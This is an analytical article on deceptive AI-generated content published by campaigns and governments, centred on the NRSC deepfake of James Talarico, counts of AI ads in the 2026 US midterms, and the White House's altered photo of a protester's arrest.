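# Deceptive AI Content from Campaigns, Governments, Militaries and Companies

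## What counts as deceptive AI content from a legitimate institution

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or materially altered with artificial intelligence. Legitimate institutions such as political parties, governments, armed forces, police, companies and universities publish synthetic media, and some of it misleads its audience, although most writing about misuse focuses on outsiders such as scammers, anonymous trolls and hostile foreign states. Here, *legitimate* means that an institution has recognised legal or social standing and may lawfully address the public. It does not imply approval of what the institution does with that standing.

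A legitimate institution's output counts as *deceptive AI content* when it is likely to give its audience a false belief about what happened, who is speaking or how many people agree. That test would be easy to apply to a forged confession, but it is harder to apply to a campaign video from Texas.

### The Talarico video

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Republicans in the US Senate, released an online ad against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas. For more than a minute, a lifelike deepfake of Talarico looks into the camera and reads old social media posts about race, religion and transgender issues. Talarico wrote the posts, most of them in 2021, but he never filmed the reading. The committee had already turned quotations from the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer into video the same way, according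 to the Washington Examiner, which broke the story in *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

The committee's defence is that the words are real. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale quotes a person familiar with its thinking as saying "all we have done is visualize them for voters using a modern tool". That is mostly right, but the transcript the NRSC published includes remarks that nobody has traced to Talarico. The figure says "So true, so true" after a line calling radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and later adds "Should have been a preacher." Dale's source had no comment on the additions. Though short, they matter because they make Talarico appear to be boasting today about a five-year-old post.

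The Texas Tribune reported that Republicans had been spreading the same quotations across social media since Talarico won the primary. Voters could already read the words, and the AI software added a performance of them, with a face, a voice and an air of pride.

The ad carries the label "AI GENERATED" in a bottom corner for almost its whole length. By Dale's account, the label appears in small text for about three seconds, shrinks and fades while the figure speaks for a minute or more, and returns slightly larger and darker for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale he missed the label the first time he watched the ad, so a voter scrolling on a phone may well miss it too.

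The ad's sponsor also broke no law. No federal rule constrains AI in political messaging, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), and the Texas statute on political deepfakes covers only the last 30 days before an election. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reported that Talarico won the seat in November, but the result does not show whether or how the ad affected his vote.

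### Deepfakes, deception and intent

A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The Talarico video fits this definition. Usage varies on whether a deepfake must also be meant to deceive.

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos made by face-swapping, and it still has negative connotations. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) covers 826 peer-reviewed papers, 659 of which define the term explicitly or implicitly. About 95 per cent of those 659 described deepfakes as tools of deception, and only 17 per cent allowed for an honest purpose, though a paper could be counted in both groups. A language model did the first sorting, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the imbalance is too large for coding errors to explain.

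In its July guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the European Commission (2026) uses a test that "does not require the intention of the deployer to deceive or mislead". The test is whether content resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the people likely to see it. This is wider than the ordinary meaning of "deepfake" because it covers objects, places and events as well as people.

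For institutions, a test of deception based on the audience works better than one based on motive. A ministry's or party's press officers, consultants and lawyers may all have wanted different things from the same clip, and they can nearly always point to a respectable purpose. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* (Pawelec, 2022) uses an expert group's definition of disinformation as false or misleading information designed to cause public harm intentionally, or for profit. A town hall that retouches a photograph of its own work would easily fall outside that definition. The audience test also covers unintentional mistakes, and its result can change with who is watching. The Commission accepts this. It tells publishers to consider children, the elderly and people who know little about AI, where those groups are a foreseeable part of the audience, rather than an average viewer.

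The guidelines also distinguish authenticity from truthfulness, which people often confuse. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or how it was made, and truthful if what it represents is factually correct. Most of the Talarico script is truthful as quotation, but the reading is entirely inauthentic. Much of the dispute over the ad arises because each side focuses on only one of these properties.

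Deception therefore differs from falsehood. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, one of the Commission's examples, is false but deceives nobody. True words can also mislead if someone quotes only part of them. Talarico once said that the southern border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". Tuquero (2026) recounts in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* that opponents have often quoted the part about the mat and left out the lock. A later ad from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity used AI to show Talarico rolling out the mat while armed men cheered.

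**Satire** relies on the audience seeing that the scene is made up. The same group published a parody of "My Favorite Things" in which Talarico, in a dress, sings about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Few viewers will think this performance happened, but the video may still mislead them about Talarico's position, since Talarico had said in an interview that June that minors should not have gender reassignment surgery. This is **exaggeration**, which attack ads have long used and which AI makes more vivid and cheaper to produce. It can be unfair, even dishonest, without misrepresenting an event, a speaker or a crowd. A definition of deceptive AI content that included it would also cover a good share of all political advertising. The joke has to be plain, however, and the Commission gives satirical deepfakes a lighter labelling duty only where their satirical nature is evident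 to the people exposed to them.

Ordinary **persuasion** doesn't depend on false beliefs. In an interview reported in *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), the Indian political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making an AI image of a candidate deliberately "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial, and thought the message got through anyway. *Persuasive AI*, meaning a language model that someone uses to change people's attitudes or behaviour through written messages or conversation, doesn't depend on false beliefs either. A chatbot that identifies its operator and argues from true premises is campaigning, but it becomes deceptive if it poses as a neighbour or as thousands of neighbours.

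### Event, speaker and crowd

A *false event* is one that did not happen, or did not happen as shown. In 2023, Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted unlabeled fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a public health official whom many Republicans disliked, among real photographs.

Content has a *false speaker* when the audience is wrong about whose words it is hearing. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received a call in which a synthetic version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A consultant working for Dean Phillips, a rival Democrat, had hired someone to create the voice. Dale cites the call as a precedent for the Talarico ad.

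A *false crowd* misstates how many people hold a view, or whether they hold it independently. SunStar's *Chan draws flak over fake promo videos* reported that the page of the mayor of Lapu-Lapu City, in the Philippines, carried AI-generated videos of elderly people praising the mayor's projects. The videos didn't impersonate anyone, but they showed gratitude from residents who do not exist.

Text can also create a false impression of a crowd. *Astroturfing* means making organised advocacy look like spontaneous support from many unconnected people. It was traditionally easy to spot when a hundred accounts posted the same sentence, but language models can reword the sentence for each account. Daepp and colleagues call this "AIPasta", after "copypasta", internet slang for copied and pasted text. One Indian influencer told them that without such variety, fact-checkers spot the posts as a "sponsored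 thing". Every post might be true, but together they mislead readers about how many people independently support the cause.

A single item can be deceptive in more than one of these ways. The Talarico video shows him in a reading to camera that never took place, and it also attributes invented asides to him.

### Obvious or hidden, flattering or hostile

Daepp and colleagues draw on interviews in Taiwan and India to sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal promotes or disparages its subject. A label can make AI use obvious, but more often a cartoonish or exaggerated style does.

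| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | *Soft fake*: a candidate's cloned voice sings | *Auth fake*: a candidate authorises a version of a speech dubbed into other languages |
| **Derogatory** | *Deep roast*: opposition leaders' faces replace those of actors in a Bollywood scene, bemoaning their failures | *Deep fake*: someone alters a speech to insert controversial statements |

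In this grid, Daepp and colleagues use "deep fake" only for content that is both hostile and concealed, which is much narrower than the common meaning of "deepfake." They limit the term because they think the broad meaning has led fact-checkers and officials to prepare for one kind of misuse and overlook the rest.

The Talarico video clearly belongs in the bottom row, but its column is debatable. Several features suggest a deep roast. The video carries a label, and a narrator introduces "a dramatic reading". The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* also describes the posts appearing on screen over the figure's mouth, a hollow voice echoing phrases from them, and a meme scream interrupting near the end. But the face is realistic and the label is faint. Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* calls it "all but invisible". The video probably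 fits best on the line between columns, because someone who watches the whole ad with the sound on gets several hints that it is a stunt, while someone who comes across ten seconds of it in a feed just sees Talarico beaming and saying "so true".

By contrast, an ad from the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, shows a synthetic Senator Jon Ossoff saying of farmers, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Reuters includes the line among the words Ossoff only appears to say in the ad. The script is invented, so the campaign cannot use the defence that the NRSC offered.

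The difficulty over the column applies more widely. How obvious a video is depends on the viewer as much as on the video, so one person may see a clip as a roast while another sees it as a fake.

The top right corner has a different problem, which is that the term "auth fake" implies that the subject's consent makes the content harmless. That is often nearly true. AFP's *An AI-generated prime minister is Thailand’s latest tool to counter Chinese fears* (2025) reports that Thailand's government posted a synthetic version of its own prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, reassuring Chinese tourists in Mandarin. The performance was artificial, but the government stood behind the message. In Ceres, California, the mayor posted before-and-after pictures of a rubbish-strewn site, but residents who visited found rubbish still there. According to CBS News' *Ceres mayor faces backlash over AI-enhanced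 cleanup photo*, the mayor said that staff had removed the large items, and admitted editing the image with AI: "I lightened up the picture." This content is also promotional and hidden, and the official it flatters approved it. But the false belief it creates is about the state of a car park, so the mayor's consent doesn't make it any less misleading.

*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival scheme that handles such cases better. It classifies fakes as realistic or unrealistic and as positive or negative. "Glowfakes" are realistic and positive, and include scenes that could plausibly have happened but did not. In a sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, about 10 per cent were glowfakes and about 12 per cent were "darkfakes", which are realistic and negative. The rest were unrealistic. The sample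 is small and predates the 2026 campaign, so it is weak evidence of current proportions. The Talarico video is clearly a darkfake under this scheme, which does not account for disclosure. Neither scheme covers the false crowd; Daepp and colleagues list AIPasta outside theirs.

### What standing adds

An anonymous account could have made any of these items, but an institution's audience knows who is speaking and has some reason to believe it. A police station in Tha Luang, Thailand, posted a picture of officers in sparkly dresses, supposedly undercover, with a drug suspect they had arrested. The Telegraph, the Sun and the New York Post used the picture, Ukrainian News reported, citing the Guardian. The arrest was real, but the dresses were fake. *Image of Thai police officers ‘undercover wearing drag’ is fake*, from Full Fact, reports that the page's administrator had wanted "a friendlier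 image of the police". The picture probably would not have spread so far if an anonymous account had posted it.

Legitimate institutions also benefit from legal protection, money and lawful access to good tools. American proposals to restrict campaign deepfakes run into free-speech objections, and the European labelling duty exempts deepfakes that the law authorises for criminal investigations. A well-funded campaign can buy both production and reach, and the Texas contest was among the most expensive Senate races in the country. The Lapu-Lapu videos carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video model. An altered picture of Thai border police on flood duty, which replaced their orange lifevests with helmets and body armour, carried the watermark of Google's Gemini. The people who made these apparently had ordinary access to the software and did not need to hack it.

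Unlike a throwaway account, an institution has a reputation to lose. The border police apologised and published the original photograph, though nobody was punished, according to Dawn's *Thai police apologise for AI-modified flood relief image*. When a Philippine senator and a city mayor shared what appeared to be an AI-generated video, a spokeswoman for the presidential palace said that such sharing erodes trust in government and that officials should admit the mistake, Cabato reported in *Palace calls out Bato, Baste for sharing ‘fake news’*. The NRSC, by contrast, defended its ad. Outrage can help a campaign, since coverage of a fake repeats the fake's message.

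A legitimate institution's known name may both restrain deception and make it more effective. It gives critics someone to sue, shame or vote out, but it also gives the audience a reason to believe. The institution's standing could discourage crude forgeries with invented words while adding credibility to content its lawyers will approve, such as a retouched photograph, an AI-generated resident expressing gratitude, or a synthetic likeness speaking someone's real words.

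## Election campaigns: the counts and the cases

Campaigns leave a better record than most legitimate institutions because they pay broadcasters and websites to carry their messages, and commercial firms track those purchases. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a group of American political scientists who study political advertising, started counting ads made or altered with AI during the 2026 campaign for Congress and state governorships. Its first count, on 28 May, found 33 ads, on which at least $19.7 million had been spent. Twenty of them had first run since the beginning of April.

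The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. Its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending at $137 million by 11 October, and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gave a breakdown of the 220 ads behind that figure.

| 2026 count | AI ads found | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Ads from the Republican side | Ads from the Democratic side |
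|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% | 18% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% | 11% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% | 12% |

Independent candidates and issue groups paid for the rest. Republican sponsors' share of the spending is somewhat larger than their share of the ads. They accounted for 83 per cent of the spending in September and, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), 88 per cent in October.

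The source of a post-election figure of $187 million is less clear. The figure appears in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item on the journalism site Nieman Lab. Deck credits it to Loreben Tuquero of the Poynter Institute but does not say who did the counting. It was very probably the Wesleyan Media Project. The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in 2024, so $187 million would be at least 3,700 times as much, which is consistent with Deck's statement that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

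Deck also attributes 90 per cent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, which looks like a mistake. The share was 81 per cent three weeks before the election. To raise it to 90, Republican-affiliated groups would have had to release about 200 more AI ads, nearly doubling the total, while Democrats and independents released none. The 90 per cent is more likely the Republican share of spending, which was already 88 per cent.

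### What the count misses

The project's researchers follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and watch for deepfakes and other AI visuals in the advertising they already track. AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising, estimates what each sponsor spent. In May, staff had just started coding ads for AI, so the first count relied mainly on news reports and disclaimers. By September, the count also included ads that coders had flagged as likely AI and the team had then confirmed.

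This method will miss many uses of AI, so every total in the table is a minimum. An editor who uses AI to make a sunset leaves few clues, and no federal rule requires the sponsor to disclose it. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that the team catches the obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. His example of an obvious one was an ad in the race for governor of Maine that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

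The share of AI ads without a label is probably higher than the 73 per cent recorded in October, because labelled ads are more likely to be counted. Searching for disclaimers reliably finds labelled ads, but there is no equally reliable way to find AI ads without them.

The same bias makes the trend hard to interpret. The share of ads with a disclaimer fell from about half to about a quarter in under five months. The percentages imply that labelled ads rose from 16 to about 59 while unlabelled ads rose from 17 to about 161. Some advertisers may have given up on labels, but the unlabelled count could also have surged because trained coders began looking. Of the 56 ads that the project added between September and mid-October, only about nine carried a disclaimer. The coders had been at work for months by then, so these ads are better evidence of real reluctance to label than the drop since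 May is, though still not conclusive.

Omitting a label is often legal. Greenwood notes that only 30 states require a disclaimer on AI content in political ads, and the ads ran in 34 states. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that some campaigns disclose AI use voluntarily.

The party gap could also be partly an artefact of the method. If Republicans favour flamboyant attack ads and Democrats use AI quietly for background shots, reporters and coders will notice the Republican ads more. But the October percentages imply about 178 Republican ads and 26 Democratic ones. The project would have had to miss about 150 Democratic ads and no Republican ones to close that gap, which is hard to believe. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants also found a party gap, with more Republicans than Democrats saying they use AI daily,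 according to Greenwood.

Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, explained the gap between the parties to Rogelberg by saying that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads, since leaders such as Donald Trump have backed the technology. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans themselves said that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make. Cost can't fully explain the gap, because Democrats could save the same money.

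The project's most important limit is that it counts AI ads whether or not they are deceptive. Rogelberg describes uses that range from replacing stock footage of a handshake to reproducing a candidate's likeness. Both would add one to the total, but the handshake misleads nobody about anything that matters. Whether an ad is labelled doesn't settle whether it is deceptive, since an unlabelled ad may be harmless and the March deepfake of James Talarico had a label for almost its whole length. The figures therefore don't show how many of the 220 ads would give viewers a false belief about an event, a speaker or a crowd.

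Counts of advertising spending also leave out material that campaigns post for free, even if a candidate endorses it and millions of people watch it. Spencer Pratt, who ran for office in California, became better known partly through comic-book-style AI videos of himself and his opponents. Fans made many of the videos, and Pratt shared many on his own pages, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

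### A small share of a very large total

A sum of $187 million is small compared with the rest of the campaign's spending. In May, AI ads made up about 1 per cent of the just under $2 billion that the Wesleyan Media Project had tracked in races for Congress and governor. By 9 August that total had reached $2.98 billion (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The September figure for AI ads is about 2.7 per cent of the August total, a slight overestimate because it includes almost four more weeks of spending.

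Near the end of the campaign, the $187 million was at most 2.7 per cent of spending, based on the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), which reports that spending had passed $7 billion by late October. It was at most 1.9 per cent based on AdImpact's own estimate of more than $10 billion, cited in Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

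Spending on AI ads more than doubled between early September and the election, but spending on other ads grew about as fast. AI ads' share of spending seems to have jumped between May and September and then stayed roughly level or slipped, although the totals may not cover exactly the same races. Ad spending on Ohio's Senate race alone was $211 million in the four weeks to 25 October, more than the known national spending on AI ads over the entire election cycle.

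A trade-press claim that AI accounts for "nearly a quarter" of political advertising doesn't fit these figures, at least if it means a share of spending. A quarter of $7 billion is $1.75 billion, over nine times the highest count. The project surely misses some ads, but it is unlikely to miss about nine-tenths of the spending on ads with visible AI. The claim could be true if it counts any ad whose makers used AI at some stage, for instance to tidy a script. In the consultants' survey, 83 per cent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week. But a claim that broad has little bearing on whether voters are seeing synthetic media.

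A low national share can still mean heavy exposure in particular places. Advertisers spent $96 million on the Texas Senate race in the two weeks to 11 October, 73 per cent of it on the Republican side, and several sponsors there used AI against Talarico. Texans who watched a lot of television may well have seen more AI-generated depictions of him than the national percentage would suggest.

### What the 2024 collections found

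Paid political advertising made with AI has grown sharply since 2024. Ridout said that spending on AI ads had gone "from about zero". Political AI content as a whole may have grown less, because people were already making it in 2024. Much of it circulated as ordinary posts, and the ads that existed were hard to find.

Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) had difficulty finding examples of AI content in the public ad archives of Meta and Google. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* describes staff checking political ads one at a time for a small grey line reading "digitally created". They tried exporting the ads to search them by keyword, but the companies had left the AI labels out of the exported data. The team ended up with 71 examples, many of them already national news, such as Trump's largely satirical AI images.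 The near-zero figure for 2024 may partly reflect this difficulty, so some of the growth since then is probably due to people finding a larger share of the cases.

The ad counts do not show how much of the content was meant to deceive. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed all 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and judged that half involved no deceptive intent. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that the demand for misinformation deserves more attention than the supply. In their view, making a false claim was always easier than getting people to see it and want to believe it.

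The cost argument is strong for a doctored photograph or a false caption. It is weaker for a minute of fluent video of a named opponent talking to the camera, which would have required a lookalike actor or a visual-effects studio before AI. It also depends on distribution being the main obstacle, but a national party committee already has the means to distribute its content. The figure of one half depends on Kapoor and Narayanan's decision to sort cases by intent. A test based on how the audience understood the content might count some of their harmless cases as deceptive.

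The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, built at Purdue University, covers more kinds of material. It collects politically important synthetic images and videos, as well as "cheapfakes", cruder edits that need no AI. Researchers code each item using categories from political science and communication studies. Some of the people who worked on the database also worked on the study by Wack and colleagues, in which most of the sampled deepfakes from the 2024 presidential race were unrealistic.

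These results are reasonably consistent. In 2024, a large part of political AI content, perhaps most of it, was not meant to pass as real. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, also concluded that AI had not defined that campaign. These findings may not hold for 2026, because the tools have improved and the makers have changed. The 2024 collections mix campaigns with fans, trolls and foreign operatives and over-represent content that journalists noticed, whereas the 2026 count covers sponsors who paid to run ads. The individual ads are a better guide to what those sponsors do.

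### Attack ads from the Republican side

The NRSC's earlier deepfake of Chuck Schumer, from the federal government shutdown in October 2025, shows him repeating the line "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a reporter about the politics of the shutdown, but not on camera. The repetition and the smiling face made a remark about tactics come across as delight in other people's hardship. The video had a small AI label, and the committee told critics that AI was here to stay and that campaigns should adapt.

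Axios reported that the committee had made more than half a dozen AI ads against Democrats by April 2026, including a spoof video game about the party's Senate candidates in Michigan. The committee evidently uses the same tools for cartoons and lifelike impersonation, so an "AI ad" is not necessarily a deepfake.

The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, ran an ad that falls between the two. It shows a realistic Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. By the end, the figure is drawing its own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal writes that the ad places Talarico's actual words in an unbelievable setting, while Rogelberg calls the speech a fabricated monologue. They could both be right, since the scriptwriters may have reworked his old remarks about God and gender into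 mock scripture, in which case viewers have no way to tell which phrases are his.

A notice reading "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence" appears at the 20-second mark, so anyone who stops watching earlier doesn't see it, although a politician rewriting Genesis is a clear hint that the footage is fake. Talarico replied that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes by law "because they are misleading", and accused the ad's makers of lying about a candidate.

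Paxton's campaign had little money for airtime, spending about $90,000 on advertising between mid-June and 9 August while Talarico's spent $18.1 million. That may help explain the ad's style, because an outrageous clip can spread without a media budget. Most of the money on Paxton's side came from outside groups, which can raise and spend large sums independently of the candidate. In early October, these groups accounted for 77 per cent of all ad spending in the Texas race and 82 per cent in Ohio's.

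One of those groups, Citizens for Sanity, made the ads in which Talarico sings in a dress and rolls out a welcome mat at the border. It spent a six-figure sum on the 15-second singing ad, according to Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). PolitiFact counted six AI ads by the group, which together had millions of views. The group did not reply to PolitiFact's questions. Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, accused Paxton and "special interests in DC" of "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI".

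The silence of Citizens for Sanity probably reflects how little public pressure it faces compared with the NRSC, which offered a defence, or a candidate, who eventually has to face reporters. Few voters could say who runs the group, and it has no seat to lose. Groups like it are also legitimate institutions, but they have much less reputation to protect than a party or a ministry, and so may have less reason for restraint.

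The Front Line Action, another outside group, used AI in a video against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, who is Muslim. The video discloses its use of AI and includes AI-generated scenes with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) matches it to a federal filing that lists $80,000 for media and $12,187.50 for production in opposition to El-Sayed. The filing does not name an ad, so the match is only probable. If it is right, 13 per cent of the money went to making the ad and the rest to showing it, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict.

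The label does little for El-Sayed here, since most viewers could guess that software made the pictures. The ad implies that El-Sayed has expressed such sentiments, and a disclosure label doesn't help with that because it only addresses whether the pictures are authentic.

### Democrats and a former Democratic governor

Democratic sponsors had paid for about 26 of the 220 ads by October. A month earlier, they accounted for 14 per cent of the spending, or about $11 million. Before the March primaries, The Texas Tribune (2026) described Texas candidates using AI "to mock opponents and dramatize political attacks". The best-known example from a Democratic politician comes from New York, though the politician was running as an independent at the time.

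Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor, ran for mayor of New York City in 2025 against Zohran Mamdani, who had beaten him in the Democratic primary. FiftyPlusOne notes that Cuomo's AI-made ads about Mamdani drew wide criticism. In one, a series of invented criminals announced their support for Mamdani. Cuomo's account posted it in October and soon deleted it. The campaign said a junior staff member had published an unfinished draft by mistake.

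The Cuomo campaign's video invented both a crowd and events to suggest that criminals as a group were backing Mamdani. Probably few people took the endorsements literally. The campaign disowned the video within hours, whereas the NRSC defended both its Schumer and Talarico ads. One likely reason is that Cuomo needed votes from New Yorkers who had recently voted in a Democratic primary, many of whom would have found the video offensive.

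Republicans made far more AI ads than Democrats, and most of the prominent deepfakes of opponents. But the Wesleyan Media Project has not published a breakdown of how realistic or misleading each party's ads were, so the gap between the parties in deception could be larger or smaller than the gap in AI use. These cases therefore can't show that one party is more honest than the other.

### India and Hungary

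American campaigns mostly use AI against their opponents, and the *Washington Examiner* says they use it almost exclusively in attack ads. In India's 2024 general election, candidates often used AI on themselves, hiring firms to clone their voices and place automated calls that greeted voters by name. *WIRED* reported more than 50 million AI voice calls in the two months before voting began.

The candidates have a strong defence: they had consented to the cloning, the message was their own, and no human being could telephone a whole constituency in several languages. Daepp and colleagues call this kind of content an auth fake. The defence is weakest on the greeting, because a familiar voice that uses the listener's name suggests that the politician is phoning personally, whereas an ordinary recorded message is obviously a recording. Listeners who believe the call is personal still understand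 the politician's policy correctly, but they are misled about their relationship with the politician.

American voters seem less relaxed about the practice than Indian campaigns are. In a poll of likely voters that Greenwood cites, 84 per cent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate, even though the candidate would presumably have agreed, and 95 per cent said the same of a fabricated video of an opponent. The gap is surprisingly small for two such different acts, which suggests that many people object to the imitation itself and not only to its content.

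Before Hungary's April 2026 election, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's governing party, Fidesz, published an AI video in which a small girl waits at a window for her father, and soldiers then shoot him. Fidesz presented the scene as what could happen if its opponents dragged Hungary into the war in Ukraine, which the opposition denied wanting to do.

This video would not easily be caught by a test for false events, because it doesn't present the execution as having taken place. Anyone who followed the campaign would understand it as a warning. If it deceived people, it misled them about the opposition's intentions, as a frightening poster might have done. AI generated the child, the blindfolded man and the battlefield at little cost. Campaigns have always tried to frighten voters with what the other side would do, and they can now show it in footage that looks real.

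### Progress 2028

In the last weeks of the 2024 presidential race, ads and a website called Progress 2028 presented what looked like the plans of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. The name echoed Project 2025, a conservative policy programme that Democrats had made a campaign issue. The material was approving in tone and included a mandatory gun buyback, but Harris had nothing to do with it. The conservative group Building America's Future was behind the project. A report on Facebook advertising by IDJC, a research institute at Syracuse University, describes Progress 2028 as backed by the billionaire Elon Musk.

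This was a pure case of a false speaker, because readers who took the material at face value believed that Harris's own side was addressing them. The deception needed only a logo, a plausible name and an advertising budget, not a synthetic face or voice. It had the same partial defence as the Talarico video, because Harris had supported a mandatory buyback when she ran for president in 2019, though she had since dropped the idea.

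Recognised political groups clearly don't need AI to deceive, then, and a rule that covered only synthetic media would not have applied to Progress 2028. AI does change who can be made to deliver the message. The people behind Progress 2028 could write text and let readers infer that Harris agreed with it, while two years later the NRSC could make Talarico appear to say the words himself.

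## Governments addressing their own citizens

Voters expect a campaign to argue for its own side. Governments argue too, but they also publish records of arrests, state visits and public works, which most citizens can't check for themselves. When a government alters such a record and posts it under its own name, it misleads citizens about what happened, even though they know who posted it.

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

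On 18 January 2026, protesters entered a Sunday service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a local Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official is a pastor. An ICE officer had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis eleven days earlier. On 22 January, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead the protest. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph on X that morning of an officer leading Levy Armstrong away. Levy Armstrong's expression in the photograph is neutral.

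About half an hour later, the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing. The text called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* described the image as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of editing.

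Many X users immediately said that the picture looked manipulated, and they could compare it with Noem's post. Detection software was less helpful. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) tested the picture with SynthID, Google's system for finding the hidden markers that its AI tools leave in images. The first test indicated that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI. Google asked for more tests, which gave inconsistent results, including one that rated the crying image authentic. A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy, and The Intercept rewrote its headline.

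The New York Times tried a different detector, Resemble.AI, which rated Noem's picture real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. Its reporters also asked Gemini and Grok, two commercial AI systems, to alter Noem's photograph, and got images nearly identical to the White House's, according to a passage quoted in the commentary *Beware*. This shows that the picture was easy to make, but not which tool the White House used. The original photograph proves that the White House's picture was altered. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, told CBS News that AI was likely involved but that the method was unclear.

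Image searches found no copy older than the White House post. This suggests that White House staff made the picture rather than taking it from a supporter, though search engines don't index everything.

Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, was at the arrest and said she was "calm, rational, and dignified". The next day she released a video of the arrest that her husband had filmed. In it, an agent who is also filming tells her that the footage won't be on Twitter, the Associated Press (2026) reported. If Noem hadn't posted the original and the husband hadn't been filming, the public would have had only the word of a defendant and her lawyer against a photograph from the White House.

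The government was also prosecuting the person whose face it had changed. Kushner said the picture was prejudicing potential jurors. The Intercept asked two other defence lawyers, who differed on how much it would matter in court. Jeffrey Lichtman thought some people might read the tears as guilt, and would have used the post as evidence that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby didn't expect a judge to impose any meaningful sanction, and thought the federal charges themselves were the real outrage.

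### Whether a meme is obvious

The White House didn't deny altering the picture. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, wrote on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." When CBS News asked whether the photograph was altered, the press office sent a link to that post. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) called this an indirect acknowledgement.

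Dorr didn't spell out the argument, but presumably it is that memes are jokes, that people who follow the White House online know it posts them, and that nobody should read one as a news photograph. This would be a fair defence of much of what the administration publishes, because the scenes are absurd or at least easy to recognise as fantasy. PolitiFact's list of Trump's AI posts includes a video of two politicians as sumo wrestlers and one of Chuck Schumer saying "Nobody likes Democrats", which White House accounts also used. Two days before the arrest, Trump posted an AI image of himself holding an American flag in Greenland.

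The picture of Levy Armstrong gives viewers no such clue. The arrest was real, people do cry when officers arrest them, and the post announced the arrest as news. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, found the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons. In the Associated Press's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), Rand said the word "meme" seemed like an attempt to cast the image as a joke, presumably to deflect criticism for posting manipulated media.

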